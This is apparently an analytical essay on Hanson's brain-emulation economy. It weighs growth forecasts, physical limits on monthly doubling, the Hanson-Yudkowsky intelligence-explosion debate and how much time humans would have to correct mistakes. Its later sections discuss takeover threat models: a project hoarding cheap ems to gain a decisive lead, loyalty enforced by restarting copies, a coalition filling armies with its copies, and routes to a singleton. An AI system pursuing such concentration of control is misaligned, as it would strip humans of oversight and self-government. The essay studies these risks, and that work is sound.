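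*GATE* (2025), a model from the research institute Epoch AI, links computing power to automation, investment and growth. It includes the costs of rapid adjustment, which Hanson's 2001 model omits. Users can vary the assumptions and compare the results, so it is better suited to exploring scenarios than to predicting a single growth rate.

### Why many economists expect far less

Many economists forecast far smaller effects. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites MIT economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity, or output for a given amount of labor and capital, by at most 0.66% over ten years. Allowing for tasks that are hard to learn brings this below 0.53%, or about 0.05% a year. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, which *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites, projects that AI will make US output 1.5% higher by 2035.

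Davidson also looked at a survey in which economists forecast growth to 2100. All of them thought it 90% likely that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average. But the survey included no questions about explosive growth and no mention of advanced AI, and respondents rated their own expertise at only about 6 out of 10.

A common reason to doubt that AI will accelerate growth is that new technologies usually cause a one-time gain, after which growth returns to its normal rate. *Could AI accelerate economic growth?* argues that advanced AI could be different because it would hugely increase the effort put into developing further technologies. Hanson's equation gives some support to both views, because copying workers produces a one-time gain if nothing else improves, but much faster growth if computers keep getting cheaper.

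Other economists take automation of research seriously but expect weak links to slow it down. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use US data to estimate how much automation has contributed to past growth. They find that automation helped mainly by replacing slowly improving people with rapidly improving machines. In an earlier draft, they forecast that growth would accelerate over the next 75 years, but would make output only 4% higher by 2040 and 19% higher by 2060 than it would otherwise have been. They describe the numbers in the March 2026 version as preliminary.

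In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey thinks this is a reasonable way to measure past automation but doubts that it will change many optimists' minds. In the model, each new idea raises productivity across all tasks. Coey suggests that a model of AI might instead let researchers target particular tasks, which could matter a great deal if they chose the weak links.

In other recent models, growth depends more on how quickly automation advances. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation is fast enough. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for AI research, though it says the evidence on hard-to-automate tasks is indirect. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), accumulating data or capital alone produces only finite growth, but accumulating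 both can produce runaway growth.

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, attribute most of the gap between high and low forecasts to disagreement over whether to expect artificial general intelligence, meaning software that can do almost any intellectual task a person can. AI researchers tend to expect it, while most economists do not. The low forecasts they examined also considered only systems about as capable as GPT-4, a model from 2023.

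Hanson's scenario is on the AI researchers' side of this divide because it begins with software that can replace a worker completely. Acemoglu's estimate is about tools that take over some tasks in some jobs during one decade, so it could be correct and still be of little use for predicting how fast an economy of ems would grow.

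## Could factories, power plants and chips double in a month?

Doubling industry in a month would take technology that nobody has built, although no known physical law rules it out. Fully automated factories using today's methods could double their output in roughly a year, and a better choice among existing and older methods might cut this to between four and eight months.

Ems need computers, electricity, cooling and buildings. These depend on mines, smelters, machine shops and chip plants, which must double too, unless each ton of equipment becomes more productive. One reader commenting on Caplan's review on Econlib (2016) thought monthly doubling "perfectly reasonable" because an em needs so little, but that reason covers only what an em uses directly.

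### Factories that produce their own mass

Part of Hanson's forecast rests on an engineering clue: today's factories can produce their own mass in about one to three months.

A factory rarely produces another factory. A mill that rolls its own weight in steel within a few weeks still hasn't made the motors, furnace linings, control electronics and building that a second mill needs. It also relies on mines and power stations that its weight doesn't include. Weight is a poor measure of effort too, since a ton of chip-making equipment takes far more work to produce than a ton of steel beams.

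Comparing money values avoids part of this problem. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar note that US manufacturing adds value each year equal to about half the value of its plant and equipment. At that rate, manufacturing would take about two years to replace its plant and equipment, many times longer than Hanson's clue suggests.

### An economy that reproduces itself

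Damon Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) gives a much more detailed estimate. Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. He adds data on the equipment and buildings each industry needs and how fast they wear out. He assumes that robots and AI do all the work, production methods stay as they were in 2017, and all output goes back into growth.

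The calculation looks for a mix of industries that can all grow at the same rate:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Here *x* lists the output of every sector. For each dollar of a sector's output, *A* gives the materials and services it uses up, *D* gives the replacements for worn-out equipment, and *B* gives the equipment and buildings it must own. The output left after running costs and replacements goes into new capacity. Only one growth rate, *g*, allows every sector to have positive output. This is the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest these production methods allow, and the doubling time is 0.693 / *g*.

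In Binder's central case *g* is 0.79 a year, so output doubles in ten to eleven months. This case assumes that plants run day and night except for normal maintenance, that a robot body costs $30,000, and that matching a human brain takes about 10¹⁵ computer operations per second. With today's working hours, the doubling time is about 15 months. If robots and computing also cost ten times as much, it is just over two years. Binder finds similar results with data from other rich countries.

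Making labor free would raise the central rate only from 0.79 to 0.85. In the fastest-growing mix, robot manufacturing makes up 1.4% of output and data centers 0.5%, while construction and machinery together make up more than a third. This is a serious problem for Hanson's argument, because even if cheap workers remove the old limit on growth, the next limit is the time physical plant takes to reproduce, which is still about ten times too long for monthly doubling.

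Binder's later figures also suggest why Hanson's clue is misleading. Machine-tool makers could produce enough to replace their own plant in about 29 days, and steelmakers in about 18. But in the same calculation, the whole economy takes about seven months to double, because every sector has to supply all the others as well as itself.

### Ores, electricity and building time

Fast growth would force miners to use poorer ores. Binder expects copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines to need two to three times as much equipment per ton over the first several doublings. Mining is a small part of the economy, so this increase and a smaller one for iron and other ores lower the growth rate by only about 0.02.

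Oil is a bigger problem, since building the industrial plant for an economy four times larger would use up most of the remaining oil. With today's production methods, replacing fossil fuels would slow growth. At the costs projected for 2030, the central growth rate falls to 0.50 if nuclear plants supply all the power and to 0.45 if solar panels with four hours of battery storage do. The solar figure is probably too high because, as Binder accepts, four hours of storage is not enough.

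These resource estimates stop at an economy ten times the present size, where Binder thinks his extrapolation for copper probably breaks down. Monthly doubling would reach that point in less than four months. Aluminum could replace copper in most electrical equipment, but the ten doublings of Hanson's em era would go far beyond Binder's mining data.

Construction time matters more. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Binder thinks robot crews could finish in three to six months. Materials arrive throughout the build, so the average delay between their arrival and the building's first use would be about half that. If that delay were a year, the central growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.60.

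The table shows how far each case is from monthly doubling, which requires a growth rate of 8.3 a year:

| Case | Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central case | 0.79 | 10–11 months | 11-fold |
| With building delays and costlier mining and energy | 0.59 | 14 months | 14-fold |
| With consumption as well | 0.32 | 2.2 years | 26-fold |
| Today's working hours, robots and computing ten times dearer | 0.33 | 2.1 years | 25-fold |
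| Best mix of existing and older methods | 1 to 2 | 4–8 months | 4- to 8-fold |

The consumption figure comes from a standard economic model of how much people save. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, doubts that such models would hold during very fast growth. In the paper's simpler calculation, an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. Ems on near-subsistence wages might consume little beyond hardware and power, so consumption might slow growth less in an em economy than in a human one.

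### Better use of existing methods

The last row of the table comes from the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Today's methods suit a world where labor is expensive and interest rates are low. An automated economy would not need offices, driver's cabs or payroll departments. It would also do better with cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, because the economy would outgrow a machine built to last 30 years long before the machine wore out.

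Some older production methods would also become useful again. A steel mill from 1947 needed many more workers than a modern one, but less machinery per ton of steel, so it is the better choice if robot labor is cheap. Binder compared methods from five different years between 1947 and 2017 and used a computer to choose the cheapest for 97 of the 398 sectors. Combined with his other changes, this gave growth rates of up to 1.84. He concludes that the economy could not grow much faster than this with methods industry has already used.

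Much of the remaining gap is due to delay. Binder illustrates this with an economy that has only one kind of capital:

*g* = *a* · e^(−*g*τ)

Here *a* is the amount of new capital that a unit of existing capital produces each year, and τ is the time before the new capital starts work. When output doubles monthly, each month of delay doubles the productivity needed. With no delay, plants would have to be about 11 times as productive as in Binder's central case. This multiple rises to 21 with a one-month delay, 42 with two months and 84 with three.

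Binder estimates a delay of two to three months for buildings put up by robots, though equipment could start work sooner. Monthly doubling therefore seems to require plants at least 20 times as productive as today's, unless builders cut that delay to a few weeks. Fast ems could shorten the planning, but they could not make concrete harden or furnace linings cure a thousand times faster.

### The years before fast growth begins

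All these rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The US makes too many consumer goods and services for this, and not enough machinery and metal. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the shift with a simpler, 71-sector version of the tables, keeping people's consumption at its present level.

Machinery and metal production double within months because they start small. Electricity is the slowest of the important sectors, and Binder treats it as the best single measure of the economy's size. With plants running around the clock, electricity output takes 2.4 years to double, or about four years with construction delays. If half of output goes into investment and the average delay is six months, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3. Tearing down unneeded buildings for parts saves a few months at most.

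In Binder's model, electricity output doubles only about once in the five years Hanson allows for the transition. The whole em era might be shorter than that first doubling.

Better technology could shorten the shift. So could a head start, because companies would probably start building robots and data centers long before they could automate everything. But Binder's model assumes that all the necessary robots and software work from the first day. Hanson's transition would have to be faster than the one in the model, even though ems would still be learning to run the new factories.

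### How fast power could grow

Before a power system can double, it has to produce enough energy to build a copy of itself. If this energy payback time is *T* years, the economy cannot grow faster than 1/*T* per year, compounded continuously. Monthly doubling therefore requires a payback time of no more than 44 days. On Binder's figures, solar power built with today's methods takes about 1.6 years, which limits the economy to one doubling every 13 months.

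Binder also asked how much faster a solar power system could reproduce if engineers designed it only for that purpose. His design has very thin panels that last one year instead of 25. The system, including storage and 1,000 kilometers of transmission lines, would take about ten days to generate as much energy as it took to build. Once he includes the factories that build it and their startup time, it could double in about 16 days. Delays in moving materials could stretch this to almost a month.

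This is the best evidence that monthly doubling is physically possible, but it covers only energy. The design also needs solar cells that nobody makes on a large scale, and nobody has built the whole system. Solving the energy problem would not be enough. When Binder makes energy free in his model of today's methods, the growth rate rises only from 1.15 to about 1.5, because machine tools and steel then limit growth.

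Land would also limit fast growth. The world now uses about 18 terawatts of power, and Binder's panels could supply about 6,000 if they covered all the land on Earth. Power use could double between eight and nine times before reaching that limit, which would take less than nine months at one doubling a month. Ten doublings would need about three times as much power as the panels could supply, unless ems got more output from each unit of energy. They might, since much of their output would be computing and computers could keep getting more efficient, but the improvement would have to be large and come quickly.

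### Whether chips would hold growth back

Binder disagreed with readers who expected chips to be the main bottleneck because chip-making is complex and its equipment takes a long time to produce. Chips are a small part of the physical capital he models, and he argued that investors could make up for long lead times by building more plants. He accepted that it might be hard to build many more of the machines that print the most advanced chips, but thought it would be much easier to expand production of older kinds. He also admitted that his tables might hide the problem, because they group chip plants with other industries.

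Binder's argument works fairly well for output that doubles every year, but it is much weaker for monthly doubling, because more spending cannot shorten every step of production. A new chip plant needs time to reduce its share of faulty chips, and Binder himself lists this among the delays that AI could not eliminate.

Chips also matter more to ems than to the AI workers in Binder's model. His estimate of the brain's computing power is uncertain by four orders of magnitude, and an em may need an amount near the top of that range because it reproduces the signals of individual cells. Binder agreed that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth considerably. He expected better software to lower those costs soon, but this would be harder for ems if, as Hanson assumes, nobody understands brains well enough to redesign them.

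### Robots, rats and miniature factories

Davidson and Hadshar are more optimistic about how fast growth could become, although they call their work a rough research note. They expect the number of robots to double in about a year at first, though at one point in their appendix they say a few years. They then assume that robots get cheaper to make as more are produced. In the economy as a whole, costs have halved after about three doublings of production. If robots follow the same pattern, every three doublings would double their growth rate.

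Going from yearly to monthly doubling requires growth to speed up twelvefold. At that rate of learning, this would take about 11 doublings, or roughly four years. If costs fell faster or slower, within the range Forethought considers likely, it would take 4 to 18 doublings. The middle estimate is more doublings than the solar limit allows, so ems would probably need to get much of the improvement from research instead of waiting for experience to lower costs.

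Forethought's own calculation reaches doubling times of a few hours. It starts from fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots, so their number could grow a billionfold before energy runs short. Power plants and steel mills already exist in large numbers, so they have far less room to grow. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that slower progress in other equipment could slow the growth in robots.

They also point out that fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, which shows that complicated machines with brains can reproduce quickly. But animals eat food that other organisms have made, while a robot factory has to start with rock, and separating useful metal from rock takes much more energy. Algae don't need food and can double within hours, but as Binder notes, they cannot generate electricity or build anything large and solid. Rats, which Davidson and Hadshar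 chose as the cautious example, take longer than a month to double.

Smaller equipment could also make doubling faster. An engineer commenting on the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that most industrial processes run five times faster when the equipment is five times smaller, because parts have less distance to travel. He estimated that a miniature machine shop could copy itself in about five weeks and later build full-size equipment. Five weeks is close to Hanson's figure of a month, but the engineer's reasoning does not apply to ovens or electric motors, and a machine shop does not make its own chips.

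### Caplan's bottlenecks

Caplan calls monthly doubling the craziest claim in Hanson's book. In their exchange on Econlib, he argues that hundreds of bottlenecks would slow such growth, including zoning and other regulation, natural resources and location. Removing a few would not be enough, because larger and faster changes meet more obstacles. He grants a 1% chance that ems will appear within a century. If they do, he thinks one in a million is a generous estimate of the chance that the economy will double monthly.

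Hanson replied that people could have said the same before farming or industry. Obstacles delayed both, but people eventually overcame them. He also thought governments would have a strong reason to remove obstacles if doing so could let a city or nation dominate the world.

Caplan is right that removing one bottleneck exposes another. In Binder's model, growth is still limited by factories and power when labor is free, and by machine tools and steel when energy is free. But Caplan is far too confident in putting the odds at one in a million. His main argument is that almost all fantastic claims turn out to be false. Yearly doubling would sound fantastic too, yet it follows from ordinary production data once machines can do all the work.

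Hanson's reply shows that bottlenecks do not always prevent faster growth, but it offers little evidence about how long they last. By his own estimate, the transition to industry was only half finished around 2000, while an em economy would have about five years to make its transition.

Hanson's point about competition is more convincing for legal limits than for physical ones. Ems would live in a few dense cities, so one permissive government might be enough to get started. Binder agrees that regulation would slow automation but thinks some country would always allow it, and he discusses in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth* why competition makes restraint unstable. But a city with no zoning laws would still need copper, transformers and chip-making machines, and most of these would come from places with their own laws.

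Advanced manufacturing is a better answer to Caplan than history. If small machines could make nearly all their own parts from common materials, producing more of them would not depend on long chains of suppliers, which would remove many bottlenecks at once. But nobody has built such machines, and the arrival of ems, which Hanson assumes, would not guarantee that anyone could.

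## Why would there be many competing minds and not one superintelligence?

Hanson expects many competing minds because he thinks no em could make itself much cleverer and no project could keep a valuable discovery to itself for long. This is a strong argument against one em outgrowing the rest of the world, but a weaker one against what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "singleton", a single decision-maker with effective control over the world. A singleton could be a government or an alliance of clans, and cheap, loyal copies would help it take and keep control.

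### Hanson's premises

Hanson's case for a decentralized em economy has four premises:

1. Engineers can copy an em but can't usefully redesign it.
2. Progress comes from a great many small innovations, spread across everyone who builds and uses a technology.
3. Ems specialize and trade with one another, so no group does well alone.
4. The economy grows mainly by adding workers, not by making any mind smarter.

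In his talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) assumes that an em works only as a whole. Nobody can take out the part that makes music and use it separately, or merge two copies whose experiences have diverged. An em could get more done by running faster or making more copies of itself, but its rivals could buy the same speed and hardware.

Hanson bases his premise about innovation on ordinary technology. A tractor has thousands of parts, he wrote in IEEE Spectrum, so even a spectacular improvement in one makes the whole tractor only slightly better. He thinks most such improvements come from people who build and use things. A machine trying to improve itself in isolation would have to do without nearly all of them. *Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson 1999) lists a "local singularity" among several dreams of independence from the worldwide division of labor, which Hanson credits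 with making humans rich.

Hanson's em economy would still be much less equal than ours. In the 2012 talk, he estimated that the richest individual would own 3% of the world's wealth, compared with 0.02% at the time. Firms would be larger and have bigger market shares. Power would be spread widely only in the sense that nobody would control all of it. If the thousand leading clans divided all wages equally, each would receive 0.1%.

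### The debate with Yudkowsky

In late 2008, Hanson debated these ideas on a blog with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The posts appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). The two argued about whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that one project would overtake everyone else. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that the result would be an "intelligence explosion".

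Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which develops tools that help improve one another and keeps its main improvements secret until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. His closest real example was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 how computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that even a preview of modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because good tools also need thousands of small insights from a large community of users.

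Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's project lacked "recursivity", in which a competitor's output quickly becomes an input to its next improvement. Better tools did not change the brains of Engelbart's team, but an AI could improve the mind that does the inventing. As a precedent, Yudkowsky cited the rise of humans over other primates, which Hanson attributed to the difficulty of copying across species. Chimpanzees could not acquire human advances, but farmers and manufacturers could learn from their rivals, so the leaders in the transitions to farming and industry gained much smaller advantages.

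In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) accepts that shared knowledge limits a leader's advantage. He writes that China grows faster than Australia because it can cheaply import knowledge that others have produced. But he thinks a large enough return on self-improvement would matter more than sharing.

Yudkowsky explains this return by analogy with a nuclear reactor. Engineers use *k* for the average number of neutrons each neutron produces. The reaction grows if *k* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. In the first reactor *k* was 1.0006, and the neutron level took two minutes to double because a few neutrons appeared only after a delay. With the same *k* and no delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

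For minds, *k* stands for how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky describes three cases:

- **Below 1:** Each gain is harder to achieve than the last, and AI progress soon fades.
- **Slightly above 1:** Growth speeds up, but any one AI contributes little compared with the whole economy. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, though he notes that Hanson had not confirmed it.
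- **Far above 1:** One AI improves itself explosively by rewriting its software or taking over existing computers, without waiting for anyone to build new chip factories.

He also lists conditions that would favor one leader or many competitors:

| Condition | One leader | Many competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Designs | Too different to share improvements | Similar enough to share them |
| Number of projects | Few | Very many |
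| New discoveries | Developers keep them secret | Developers sell them widely |
| Main source of progress | The AI's work on itself | The whole economy |
| Very large systems | Act as a unit | Split into parts with their own goals |
| Early leads | Grow over time | Shrink as others catch up |

Ems fit the right-hand column fairly well because they all emulate human brains, so a method that makes one cheaper to run would probably work for the others. Yudkowsky expected AI to fit the left-hand column, but he found the alternative more believable after seeing how much open-source chess programs gained from shared improvements.

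The main disagreement is therefore about how large *k* would be. Yudkowsky gives an extreme example, which he himself considers implausible, of a trick that produces superintelligence within five seconds. Rivals would be unlikely to find the same trick in those five seconds, so the first to find it would win. Hanson thought that most self-improvement would be slow, and that anyone who expected an exception needed a positive argument for it.

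Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less about ems. Yudkowsky called them "just people in silicon instead of carbon" and did not consider Hanson's scenario an intelligence explosion. But he challenged the premise that nobody could redesign them. Hanson expected engineers to cut the cost of running the first ems by several orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky thought that anyone who could do this without driving the ems insane could also upgrade them.

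Hanson answered that the first emulations would probably include far more detail than they needed. This explains the early savings well, because engineers can remove a detail and check whether the em still behaves normally, even if they don't understand how it thinks. It explains later savings less well. Researchers could also experiment on a running em much more freely than on a living brain, so they might learn how brains work during the em era.

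### How long a lead would last

Hanson doubted that the first project to emulate a brain would be much more than a year ahead of its rivals. He could not imagine many different ways to do it, and he expected news of a success to attract enormous investment. He also thought the first team to succeed might not be the first to sell emulations or make them cheap. He thought the leading nation might dominate the world as much as Britain once did, but he did not expect it to take over unless a strong world government or a powerful cartel already existed.

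A one-year lead is large in an economy that doubles every month. An em economy that grew at that rate for a year before its rival started would reach 4,096 times its original size. If both then grew at the same rate, the gap would never close. A city that began with 1% of world output would overtake the rest of the world combined in less than seven months if everyone else grew at today's pace. In his reply to Caplan, Hanson acknowledged that one city or nation might come to dominate in this way.

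The advantage would probably be smaller in practice. Hanson expected regulators and customers to take months or years to accept ems, so rivals could catch up technically before fast growth began. A growing city would also need metals and machines from elsewhere, and paying for them would make its suppliers richer. But even a three-month head start would mean an eightfold lead once growth reached a doubling every month.

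Carl Shulman, a researcher who contributed guest posts to the debate, argued that the leader might not sell ems at first. Once an em engineer costs less to run than a human engineer costs to hire, the project can use ems to develop cheaper ems. His model has one equation:

growth of *s* per year = *h* × *e*(*s*)

Here *s* is the total research done so far, in researcher-years, *h* is the amount of computer hardware, and *e* is the number of em researchers that each unit of hardware can run. More research makes ems more efficient, so *e* depends on *s*.

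The outcome depends on how *e* changes with *s*. If *e* rises in proportion to *s*, research grows exponentially, and ten times as much hardware makes it grow ten times as fast. If *e* rises only with the square root of *s*, efficiency increases by the same amount each year. More hardware increases that yearly amount but does not cause an explosion. Nobody has measured this relationship for ems. Shulman expected large gains because a national government could give the project much of the country's computing power, enough to run millions of em engineers where only thousands of people had worked before.

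Hanson called this a basic economic confusion. A company that uses an em in its own laboratory gives up the rent it could have earned from someone else, so it gets no discount on research. He is right if there is an open market for ems. But Shulman was describing a project that was the only one with cheap ems and might lose its secret by selling them. It would have good reason to wait before selling, and Shulman pointed out that companies and armies often keep technical secrets for at least a few months.

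Shulman also thought no American or Chinese president who understood the technology would leave it in private hands. Hanson replied that ems were no more likely to produce a single winner than most other inventions that lower costs. His own growth forecast makes this hard to accept, since no earlier invention let its first owners double their economy every month.

### Copies that act as one

Even if no project gained a lasting lead, large groups of ems might come to behave as a single actor. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) calls such a group a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims.

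Shulman thinks competition would favor these groups. An employer could save an em at its most alert, use a copy for a short task, delete the copy and start again with a fresh one. Researchers could train thousands of copies in different ways and keep only the best. Both methods would work better if the copies didn't object to deletion. Where wages are near subsistence, even a modest productivity gain would let one group outbid others for hardware.

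He also says that, to keep the group loyal, its leaders could test copies of an em in staged situations until they were confident of its motives, then make as many more copies as they needed. After a short period of work, they would replace each copy with a fresh one from the same saved file, so the copies' values would have no time to change. An army or police force staffed this way could have the same loyalties throughout.

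Some people might accept these terms. Shulman cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Other ems might accept deletion for the same reasons soldiers risk their lives.

Shulman gives the example of a war in which a surprise attack would destroy the enemy but also kill 90% of the attacker's own population. This would be a disaster for ordinary people, but a superorganism could replace the lost copies on captured hardware and might consider the losses routine.

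Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values are hard to maintain. Cells in one brain cooperate more closely than members of a family, and a small team is more united than a nation. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, and nobody can merge what they have learned back into one mind. If their owner keeps restarting them from the same file, they stay loyal but stop improving.

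Hanson also argued that property, contracts and trade would provide most of the benefits Shulman describes. Before copying itself, an em could agree that a copy will end when it can no longer pay for its hardware, which would require much less devotion than a superorganism does. He accepted that em organizations might be somewhat larger than today's, but saw no reason for them to grow to the size of the world.

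Hanson has the better argument about the economy as a whole, where workers need to adapt to many tasks. His argument is much weaker for guards, inspectors and soldiers, whose employers may value loyalty more than new ideas. Hanson also predicts in his book that short-lived spurs will do most em work. If so, most workers in his scenario already give up the chance to learn from their tasks, and Shulman's method would sacrifice little additional learning.

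### Rulers and coalitions

Hanson concedes in *The Age of Em* that strong central rulers would be more feasible than they are now, because a ruler could run faster than everyone else and give sensitive jobs to copies of himself.

In the 2012 talk, Hanson illustrates the advantage with a company of 341 people, in which every boss has four subordinates. Today the top 21 managers spend most of their time in meetings. One em who ran 21 times faster could do all their jobs and would need far less coordination at that level.

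Rulers could also reassure citizens without revealing secrets. A copy of the ruler and a copy of a citizen would meet inside a sealed computer, which Hanson calls a "safe". The ruler's copy would explain everything, and only the yes-or-no verdict of the citizen's copy would leave the safe. This might make people more willing to accept a powerful government.

Clans would be political units as well as families. Hanson expects ems to trust their clans more than people today trust an identical twin. He also expects clans to negotiate wages, share legal liability and discourage arguments among their members. Shifting coalitions of clans might dominate the politics of firms and cities. Hanson considers this wasteful because the coalitions would spend heavily on lobbying and keep reversing each other's policies. He expects ems to try many ways of limiting these coalitions.

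As long as the coalitions keep shifting, they also keep any one coalition from taking over. The greater danger is a coalition that wins once and then fills the police and army with its own copies. Hanson told Shulman that copies would probably quarrel as twins do and split into factions as ideological movements do. That seems likely for copies that live separate lives for years, but less likely for copies that their ruler replaces every evening.

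A coalition would also have fewer governments to defeat or absorb if there were only a few large cities. Hanson expects large cities to lead to fewer small wars but more big ones.

### How many powers could become one

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls an outcome with several competing powers "multipolar" and argues that it might not last.

Bostrom describes three ways a singleton could form later. Another technological breakthrough, such as a move from ems to AI designed from scratch, could give one power a decisive lead. Organizations could grow much larger if copies with the same goals removed the usual conflicts between employers and employees. Or the competing powers could unite by treaty to avoid wars and wasteful competition. He does not claim that any of these is certain.

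Shulman had already suggested how ems could enforce a treaty. Two governments that distrust each other would form joint inspection teams from copies of both sides. The teams could examine everything in either country, but could send out only short public messages, and their employers would regularly restore them to an earlier saved state. They could therefore report a violation without passing on military secrets. Hanson doubts that governments could manage surveillance this strong, yet his own book describes much the same technique, in which police spurs search private records and report only crimes.

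Ems might also want a singleton. Shulman argues that without one, competition could force them to adopt risky changes to their minds that raised productivity but damaged their sanity or values. A world government could stop this, but it could also become a permanent dictatorship.

A breakthrough in AI may be the most likely of Bostrom's three routes, because it does not require ems to stay loyal or governments to agree. In her talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon describes brain emulation as "not a stable resting point". Hanson leaves this possibility out of most of his analysis. When someone in his 2012 audience asked whether individual minds would eventually merge into one, he replied that something like that would probably happen, but not during the early period he was describing.

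### Whether the em economy would itself be superintelligent

Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence. A *speed* superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A *collective* superintelligence combines many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing organization or society at a wide range of tasks. A *quality* superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

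A kilo-em would be a speed superintelligence. It could read a six-hour book in about 22 seconds and finish four years of study in a day and a half. But it would not be a quality superintelligence, because Hanson expects ems to stay close to the range of human ability.

The em economy as a whole would probably be a collective superintelligence. Bostrom's example of one is an imaginary planet with our communications technology but a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is as gifted as Newton or Einstein, the planet would have about 700,000 of them alive at once and would make discoveries very quickly. An em workforce that started at the size of today's human workforce and doubled every month would be about a million times larger after 20 months.

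The comparison probably overstates what the ems could do. The geniuses on Bostrom's planet would all have different brains, but most ems would be copies of about a thousand people and might often have the same ideas. Hanson also cites a square-root rule for research, by which a million times as many researchers would produce only a thousand times as much progress. That would still far exceed anything a human society has achieved.

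A collective superintelligence does not need a common purpose. Its members could compete, keep secrets and fight wars, as Hanson expects, and still solve problems that no human society could, perhaps including how to build a much smarter mind. Shulman asked whether a million copies of an expert, each running a thousand times faster than a human, could really fail to solve that problem in a month. Together they would have about 83 million years of working time. Hanson expected the problem to be very hard but accepted that such a wealthy society "may well be up to the task".

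## How much time would anyone have to notice and correct a mistake?

Fast ems would have plenty of time to think about a mistake, but humans would have very little. The ems' extra thinking time would do little to speed up a correction that depended on construction or human consent.

### Three clocks

A delay in the em economy can be measured in calendar time, economic doublings, or subjective time. Calendar time determines how much construction or shipping can happen. The number of doublings determines how much the economy grows, along with any mistake that grows at the same rate. Subjective time determines how much thinking each mind can do.

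| Calendar time | Doublings, at one a month | Growth in output | Time for a kilo-em |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.03 | 2% | 2.7 years |
| One week | 0.23 | 17% | 19 years |
| One month | 1 | 2-fold | 83 years |
| Three months | 3 | 8-fold | 250 years |
| One year | 12 | 4,096-fold | 1,000 years |
| Two years | 24 | 17-million-fold | 2,000 years |

A kilo-em, which runs at 1,000 times human speed, would experience slower economic change than we do. An em running at 180 times human speed would experience about the same pace of change as people do now.

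A human would have one month between doublings of the economy. A parliament elected for two years would sit through 24 doublings, which would take 360 years at today's pace. If statistics were collected once a quarter, the economy would grow eightfold between readings.

Some ems would have even less time than humans. A slower em needs less computing power but the same memory, so beyond some point slowing it further saves almost nothing. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, reports that Hanson used this to estimate that the slowest ems would run at between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed. Even at the top of that range, a two-year era would last about a minute for them, so they could not help correct a mistake.

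### How much warning growth would give

In a 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson described how the change might begin if it were as gradual as the industrial revolution. Output would start to double annually within three years of "a noticeable departure from typical fluctuations". Over the next two years it might grow a million-fold, which is 20 doublings, or one every five weeks on average.

Hanson gave dates for a similar path in his earlier paper on growth modes. In that illustration, the new mode has a doubling time of 2.3 weeks and mixes with the old economy as gradually as industry mixed with farming (a CES power of 0.094). Its effect becomes noticeable in 2041, when the growth rate is 6% higher than before. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did between two million B.C. and 2040.

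Putting these values into his formula gives roughly this path:

| Year | Growth over the year | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 6% | 0.1 |
| 2041 | 7% | 0.1 |
| 2042 | 8% | 0.1 |
| 2043 | 14% | 0.2 |
| 2044 | 43% | 0.5 |
| 2045 | 3.6-fold | 1.8 |
| 2046 | about 60-fold | 6 |
| 2047 | about 11,000-fold | 13.5 |

The path runs a few months behind Hanson's description, since growth doesn't exceed that of all earlier history until early 2048. It agrees well with the 2008 article, because output grows about 700,000-fold over 2046 and 2047. It starts from 6% growth, about twice the present rate, because growth in the fitted model has already sped up by then.

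Nobody would notice the change in 2041, when growth would rise from about 6.3% to 6.7%, well within normal variation. The 14% growth of 2043 would be unmistakable, but the figures would not be complete until the year was over. If a government took office in January 2044 for a four-year term, the economy would be nearly four million times larger by the end of that term.

The warning time could be much shorter. It depends mainly on the CES power, and the industrial revolution may be the wrong precedent. The power was 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, and with that value growth would go from 6% above its old rate to half its new rate in about 12 weeks.

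Hanson's account of ems gives some reason to expect the sharper change. He told Klein that ems would be "very close substitutes" for human workers, and in his formula close substitutes produce an abrupt transition. But em cities would need metals and machines from the old economy, so the two economies would also help each other for a while. The path in the table is therefore one of the cases that allow more time to notice and correct a mistake.

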